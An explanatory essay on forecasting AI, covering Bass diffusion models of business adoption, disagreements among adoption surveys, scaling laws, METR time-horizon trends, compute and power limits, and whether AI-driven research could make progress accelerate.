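In 1969 the American marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model for sales of new products. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, it grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor 1 − F is the share who have not adopted yet. Each of them adopts at a yearly rate of p regardless of what other people do, for example after seeing an advertisement. The term qF adds the rate at which they copy existing adopters, which rises as adopters become more common.

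The Bass model with p set to zero is the SIR model without recovery. Adopters are the infectious people, everyone else is susceptible, and q replaces the transmission rate β. A positive p works like infection from outside the population, so adoption can start with no existing adopters. The model leaves out recovery because Bass was modelling first purchases of durable goods. That assumption suits refrigerators better than software subscriptions, which a firm can cancel.

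Across many earlier products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. Adoption is then fastest after

ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.7) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years,

when 46% of eventual adopters have joined and another 11% are joining each year. After ten years the share is 81%. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of this type, notes that the curve matches the sales of many real products. But it is much easier to fit a curve to a finished history than to forecast from the first few years.

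### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

F is a share of *eventual* adopters, so a forecaster also needs the ceiling, m, the share of all firms that will ever adopt. The table compares two technologies. The first has m = 40%, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and the second has m = 90%, p = 0.0136 and q = 0.33.

| Year | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
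| 3 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 33% | 49% |
| 15 | 39% | 78% |

No survey of firms could separate the two curves in the first four years. If A is the share of all firms that have adopted, the Bass equation becomes

dA/dt = pm + (q − p)A − (q/m)A².

Very different ceilings can give almost the same first two terms. The last term separates the curves, but it is tiny while A is small.

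The American figures for AI show how much this matters. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, a continuous growth rate of roughly 0.5 a year. The Bureau then broadened the question. On the new wording the share rose from 18% at the end of 2025 to the 25.0% that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported in December 2026, or roughly 0.34 a year. If imitation drives nearly all adoption, the growth rate r falls below q as the market fills up, and the ceiling is

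m = A × q / (q − r).

With q at 0.5 and recent growth, r, at 0.34, m is 78% of businesses. If r was really 0.25, m is 50%, and if it was 0.4, m is 125%, which is impossible. The change of question alone could produce errors that large in r.

Forecasters have had the same problem with solar panels. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) notes that while growth stays at its early rate, r equals q and the formula gives an infinite ceiling. According to *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), good estimates require data from after growth peaks. For a typical product, nearly half of the eventual adopters have joined by the time of that peak.

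*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) measured how well two models predicted the number of new adopters in later quarters. A Bass model fitted to early data was off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households decide when to buy. The Bass model includes imitation, which is a real mechanism, but it leaves out the price, the savings and the option to wait, and these mattered more here.

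A forecaster with little data can instead take p and q from similar products or ask managers for their opinions, two approaches that *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes. The forecast then depends mainly on a reference class or on expert judgment, even though an equation produces it.

### Lags from the past

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies. They found an average lag of 41 years, which fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may be an artefact, since technologies invented after 2000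 are too new to show a 50-year lag.

These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and heavy use comes later. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow the S-shaped logistic curve when it is measured by intensity of use. A firm counts as an adopter once it buys its first computer, but it may keep buying more for decades.

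The best-known example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Power stations began to supply American cities in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, and didn't reach about half until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings. Few owners would scrap a serviceable factory to do this, so much of the change didn't happen until new factories were built.

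Customers can adopt AI without waiting for new wiring or other construction on their own premises, though someone still has to build the data centres. Workers reach a chatbot through phones and computers they already own, and a software company can add AI to an existing product in an overnight update. Prices are falling quickly, and open-weight models give firms an alternative to the leading companies' services.

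But firms still have to reorganise to use AI. They have to connect the software to their records, decide who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes, and change the order in which people do things. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes McKinsey's yearly survey, which found that the companies with the largest gains had redesigned their workflows instead of inserting AI into existing ones. This resembles David's account of the factories, although a survey can't show that the redesign caused the gains. About 20% of respondents said that operating costs were limiting their use of AI.

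### Why the adoption figures disagree

The Census figure of 25% gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 30,000. Yet 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of the workforce (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). By October 2026, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

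Surveys disagree about how widely firms use AI, and weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. In late 2025, 18% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, while a survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used it. Allen thinks the difference in samples and units is probably the biggest reason. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weighted the Bureau's survey responses by employment and got 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest may come from who answers and what they count as use. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use, while people answering the Census survey may leave out trivial uses.

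The reported adoption rate also depends on the survey's wording. It almost doubled because of the 2025 change from asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Willison reports that since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The December figure may therefore not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

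Payment records show a higher adoption rate. More than half of businesses had paid for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

Surveys of workers count people instead of businesses. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The table also includes earlier results from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and a second-quarter 2026 figure from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

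| Quarter | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | Use it daily |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 40% | 8% |
| Third, 2025 | 45% | 10% |
| First, 2026 | 50% | 13% |
| Second, 2026 | 52% | 15% |
| Third, 2026 | 53% | 16% |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the share of employees who used AI at all grew by about a sixth, while the share who used it daily grew by more than half. Fewer people may be starting to use AI while existing users use it more often, though quarterly changes of one or two percentage points could be sampling noise.

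Daily use is still a poor measure of how much work AI does. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among workers, 45% used AI for work at least monthly, but the 9% who said it saved them eight hours a week or more accounted for over half of the hours saved.

### Wide use, little profit

In McKinsey's survey, 89% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37% reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The survey covers many large companies, so the 89% is not an estimate of AI use among businesses in general.

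Results from other countries are similar. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

A simple product shows how wide use can go with a small effect:

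gain in output = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent on tasks where it helps × time saved on those tasks × share of the saved time that becomes extra output.

Suppose the four values are 50%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a gain of about 0.6%, which most managers would struggle to detect in their accounts. Getting every worker to use AI would only double the gain. Raising the second value from 10% to 50% would multiply it by five, but that would require redesigning jobs.

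Employment figures are harder to interpret. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Yet Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. Both can be true if a few industries account for most of the losses. Firms may also overlook jobs they would have advertised without AI.

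### Forecasts that have come due

Few published forecasts of AI adoption have both a date and an outcome. The longest series comes from the Census survey, which asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these answers with actual use. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then faster, then close to expectations. The first two examples in the table come from TechInformed's account of the paper, the third from Lichtenberg and the last from McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*.

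| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, third quarter of 2023 | Growth over six months in the share using AI | Over 25% | 14% |
| US firms, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share using AI in the second quarter of 2026 | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| US firms, mid-2026 | Share using AI in late 2026 | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| McKinsey's respondents, mid-2025 | Share of organisations where AI would cut staff within a year | 32% | 14% |

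A straight-line extrapolation did better than the firms on the third forecast. The share rose from 18% in December 2025 to about 21% in the spring, and continuing at that pace gives about 25% in late November. But trends can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, which Willison reproduced, that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. A forecaster who extended that decline would have been badly wrong. Use among those companies, as measured by the broader question, rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

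Respondents predicted AI's effect on their staffing much less accurately than firms predicted whether they would use it. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 39% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the following year. If the same fraction of these expectations comes true as last time, about 17% will see a reduction. This estimate is weak because it relies on one earlier comparison, but it is better than taking the 39% at face value.

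### Institutions or agents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow-changing institutions limit the effect of AI. AI methods can improve within months, but useful products take longer because they must be reliable in real use. To adopt those products, organisations then need time to change their routines, training and rules. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution add further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor use the slow electrification of factories, which Paul David described, as a precedent. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people increasingly employed to direct and supervise it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

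Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposing case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. Such an agent could join a company like a new employee, use its existing software and complete whole projects. Companies would have to redesign their work much less than they would for a tool, because they already know how to bring in new employees. He predicted that the economic effect could arrive suddenly, because agents might become good enough to do whole jobs before most firms had finished integrating weaker systems.

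The disagreement is partly about whether multiplying the four shares will remain a good way to estimate AI's effect. That method assumes a person does the job with AI's help. If an agent does the whole job, the effect no longer depends on how many employees use AI or for how many hours. Adoption would still be limited because firms must trust the agent with money and private records, and because much work is physical. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest in regulated industries, where a new firm built around agents would need the same licences as an old one. It is weaker in industries such as software, where new firms can start without old routines, as new factories could start without shafts and belts.

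The flat share of companies reporting a profit effect fits both views, since Aschenbrenner also expected modest effects before agents could do whole jobs. The spread of agents is a better test. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If agents were as easy to bring in as new employees, the share should have risen among smaller organisations too. Agents in mid-2026 apparently still required money and technical staff. However, firms were quick to change how they acquire software, as 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it with coding agents.

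### Where the mechanism holds

Over a year or so, forecasts of how many firms use AI at all meet most of the five conditions. Imitation, falling prices and easy access all push the number up, and no obvious omitted factor is likely to reverse that soon. The Census Bureau measures use every two weeks, the total reflects decisions by millions of firms, and errors have stayed within a few percentage points. Growth over the past year points to about 28% or 29% of US businesses by mid-2027, and firms' own expectations give 28.2%. Since the last such expectation was 2.3 points too low, 27% to 32% is a reasonable range. A forecast for 2035 doesn't meet the conditions, because nobody can yet measure the ceiling on adoption.

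Intensity of use is less predictable. It has no agreed unit, and a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the time saved, so an average can shift when that group changes its habits. The measure may also change meaning if agents work for hours unprompted. Daily use has risen by six percentage points in a year, and a forecaster could extend that trend for another year with a wide margin of error. A Bass curve adds little, because it describes when people start using a technology, not how much they use it.

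AI's economic effect meets almost none of the conditions for forecasting from mechanisms. Researchers have no good early measure of how fast firms reorganise, and agents that do whole jobs could change that process. Many firms contribute to the total, but a recession or a much better agent would affect them all at once, so the forecast errors for individual firms would not cancel out. The estimate is also a product of four values, so their errors multiply. If each value could be twice or half the best guess, the result could be 16 times too high or too low.

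Expert judgment about AI adoption is available but unproven. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect in the previous three. A forecaster could use that estimate for a scenario in which firms reorganise gradually, and give a separate probability to one in which AI agents take over whole jobs. In the second scenario, profits should rise soon after firms bring in agents, even at firms that have changed little else.

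## How fast the most advanced AI improves

Whether agents can take over whole jobs depends largely on how fast the *frontier*, the most capable AI systems at any given time, improves. Part of this improvement has a well-measured mechanism, so engineers can calculate how much computing power a planned data centre will provide and roughly how well a model trained there will predict text. They can't calculate from this which tasks the model will be able to do, so forecasters mostly extend trends in test results. Those trends could speed up or slow down if AI takes over AI research.

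### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token. Its *training loss* is the average log score of these predictions. *Scaling laws* are equations that predict this loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

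where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as much compute would allow parameters and tokens to each grow about 3.2-fold, which lowers the loss to 1.86. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Other researchers later refitted the data and got different constants but a curve of the same shape.

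OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a reasoning test called hindsight neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so a forecast that extended it would have got the direction wrong.

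A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. To predict such a jump, a forecaster would need to know the number of steps, how the loss affects each one and whether the model can correct its mistakes, but nobody has measured these for most real work. Companies also now train models heavily by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful answers, and a scaling law for text prediction does not cover that stage.

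### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). It measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

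| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole record. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached about a human work week on a new set of longer tasks. It puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, which means roughly tenfold growth a year.

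A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* considers a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human-equivalent work. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h). If h is 40 hours, the horizon is 13 hours for 80% success and 35 minutes for 99%. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was slightly wider, at two doublings, which would put the 80% horizon at 10 hours.

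The doubling time is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of an earlier set of 228 tasks, so it used experts' estimates instead.

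Multiplying the length of a task by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but its finding weakens the case for assuming that the next tenfold increase will be like the last.

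The longest time horizons are the least certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it, and METR warned that results above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

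### How well the trend carries over to real work

In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through the best score from each date gives 79% a year later, and a straight line through the log-odds of those scores gives 95%. Two dates are too few to show which line fits better, as with the Wuhan case counts.

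AI companies' internal results are lower than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours rather than 40. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds an even wider gap at 80% success, where extrapolations of METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

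Much of this gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, who take longer than a researcher working on familiar code, and because its early tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. In real work, a colleague may reject code that passes every test. The gap makes METR's horizon a poor estimate of the work an agent can take over, but the growth could still be real.

OpenAI's figure also doubled, from 23% in March. That increase means the horizon doubled every 7.6 months under the constant-failure model, or every 4.6 months under METR's curve with a two-doubling gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Both rates are slower than a doubling every 3.6 months, although researchers may have given their agents harder tasks by October.

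### How forecasters did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. Three covered mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY), and the fourth was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

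| Question | Experts' probability for the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These probabilities give the experts an average log score of 1.55 and the superforecasters 2.60, where lower is better. This is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better, because the same burst of progress decided all four questions. The experts may have been more optimistic about technology in general. They also expected more than the superforecasters did from hydrogen fuel and machines that capture carbon dioxide, where the superforecasters were closer to the outcome.

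Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours both rules.

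Trend extrapolation is less useful when a test is new. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI results each year. The best score on the MATH test was then about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual result was 50%. They had hardly any trend to extend and stayed close to the latest score, much as the mpox forecasters did.

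Forecasters may also have to choose between trends. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case growth had sped up. By November the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours, though on different tasks. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published a faster doubling time of 131 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, that rate gives 34 hours by 20 November. Her adjustment was in the right direction, but switching to the recent trend would have been more accurate.

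Long-range forecasts are harder to judge because nobody can score them yet. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers on when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a separate panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to people's beliefs about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy is little help in choosing whose long-range forecasts to trust.

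### Chips, power and construction

The compute available for training is easier to forecast, because it is a simple product:

compute = chips × calculations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. One gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore run about 700,000 of them. If they work at 40% of capacity for 100 days, they do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ calculations, more than 100 times the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

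Long construction times give forecasters advance notice. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, and volume production began in late 2024. Power lines can take a decade. Data centres are faster to build. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused Memphis factory in about four months, but it still needed finished chips and electricity. Most of the chip factories and power stations that will supply the most advanced AI in 2028 must already exist or be under construction, so a forecaster can count them.

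These limits also show roughly when growth in training compute must slow. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while chips do about 1.4 times as many calculations per unit of energy each year. If training runs stay the same length, the power they need must grow about 2.9-fold a year. If a leading run needs one gigawatt today, its counterpart would need about 23 gigawatts in three years and 67 in four, and 67 gigawatts is about a seventh of average American electricity use. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that a run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint. Fourfold yearly growth would reach about that size by 2030, so the trend could continue until then but not much longer.

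A limit on compute would slow progress but might not stop it. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, better algorithms alone would keep progress going at slightly more than half its current speed, or less if many algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs.

### Three companies, three accounts

AI could offset such a slowdown by doing more of the research itself, and the leading companies report very different effects so far. OpenAI's agents had an overall success rate of 46%, but their results differed greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

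Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The statements may cover different models or periods, but the October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index.

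METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data. They estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the same measure gives 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

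OpenAI's and Google's results are more compatible than they look. On the generous assumptions that agents do 46% of all research work and that this work takes no human time, researchers would work 1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as fast. But research also requires experiments, which use scarce chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms would improve √1.85 = 1.36 times as fast. Since algorithms account for only about half of progress, the most advanced AI would improve about 20% faster, which is hard to see in a year or two of test scores.

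Anthropic's figure is remarkable by the same arithmetic. Doubling overall progress without extra compute would require algorithms to improve about 2.8 times as fast and researchers to work about eight times as fast. Cotra (2026) uses the same reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

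Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain from a newer model, but the experiment covered only one well-defined task and did not compare working with AI to working without it.

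Informed people had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop gathers pace depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, where efficiency means the capability a company gets from fixed hardware. If AI does all the research, yearly effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes

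2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The threshold is 1, as it is for the reproduction number of a virus. When r is above 1, however, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes six months and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 years | 49 years |
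| 0.8 | 12 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 25 days | 1.2 years |

Published estimates cover this whole range. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, put r at about 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep detailed records of their improvements. Chess may be a poor guide to language models, but better data are scarce because frontier companies rarely publish figures on their research effort.

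The larger dispute is about chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour grows, doubling labour raises research output by 41%, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. One reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, which brings the threshold back to 1. The counterargument is that researchers must test many ideas at close to full scale, which keeps growing.

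Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In their basic analysis, labour could readily replace compute, but when they assumed that experiments must grow as frontier models do, the same data implied that it hardly could.

Because of these two uncertainties, we don't know whether progress will accelerate or slow. If we read Davidson and Houlden's range as a 90% interval and assume that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve, there is a 61% chance that r is above 1 and a 22% chance that it is above 2. Two forecasters who agree about r may still disagree about whether progress will accelerate or slow, solely because they disagree about experiments.

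Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show that r is above 1. Progress can accelerate even with r below 1 while AI's share of the research rises from almost nothing towards 100%, because each year adds a new source of labour. r determines whether the acceleration continues only once that share stops rising. Cotra notes that extending the compounding would bring superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. That is a scenario projection, and its main assumption is untested.

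### What a forecaster can use

Forecasts of compute over the next two or three years meet most of the five conditions. Chip and power capacity are measurable, construction times are fairly stable, and a modest error in either produces a modest error in total compute. The forecasts meet the fourth condition least well, because a few companies and governments decide how much to build.

The time-horizon trend meets fewer conditions because it has no mechanism behind it, but it is still useful for about a year ahead. If the 40-hour estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, doubling every 196 days would bring the time horizon to about 145 hours by November 2027, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 400 hours. That is roughly one to two and a half months of human work, on tasks with checkable answers. Forecasts for office work should be much lower, with a wider range, because research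 tasks inside AI companies already show a gap of tenfold or more.

Fully automated research fails all the conditions except perhaps the fourth. The need for experiments is part of the loop and could reverse the result. Nobody has measured r in a company where AI runs the research, and r may fall as the best ideas run out. The effect of a small error in r also grows with every doubling. A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities to acceleration, steady progress and a slowdown. They should also watch whether the doubling time keeps shrinking once AI's share of the research has levelled off and compute is growing no faster than before.
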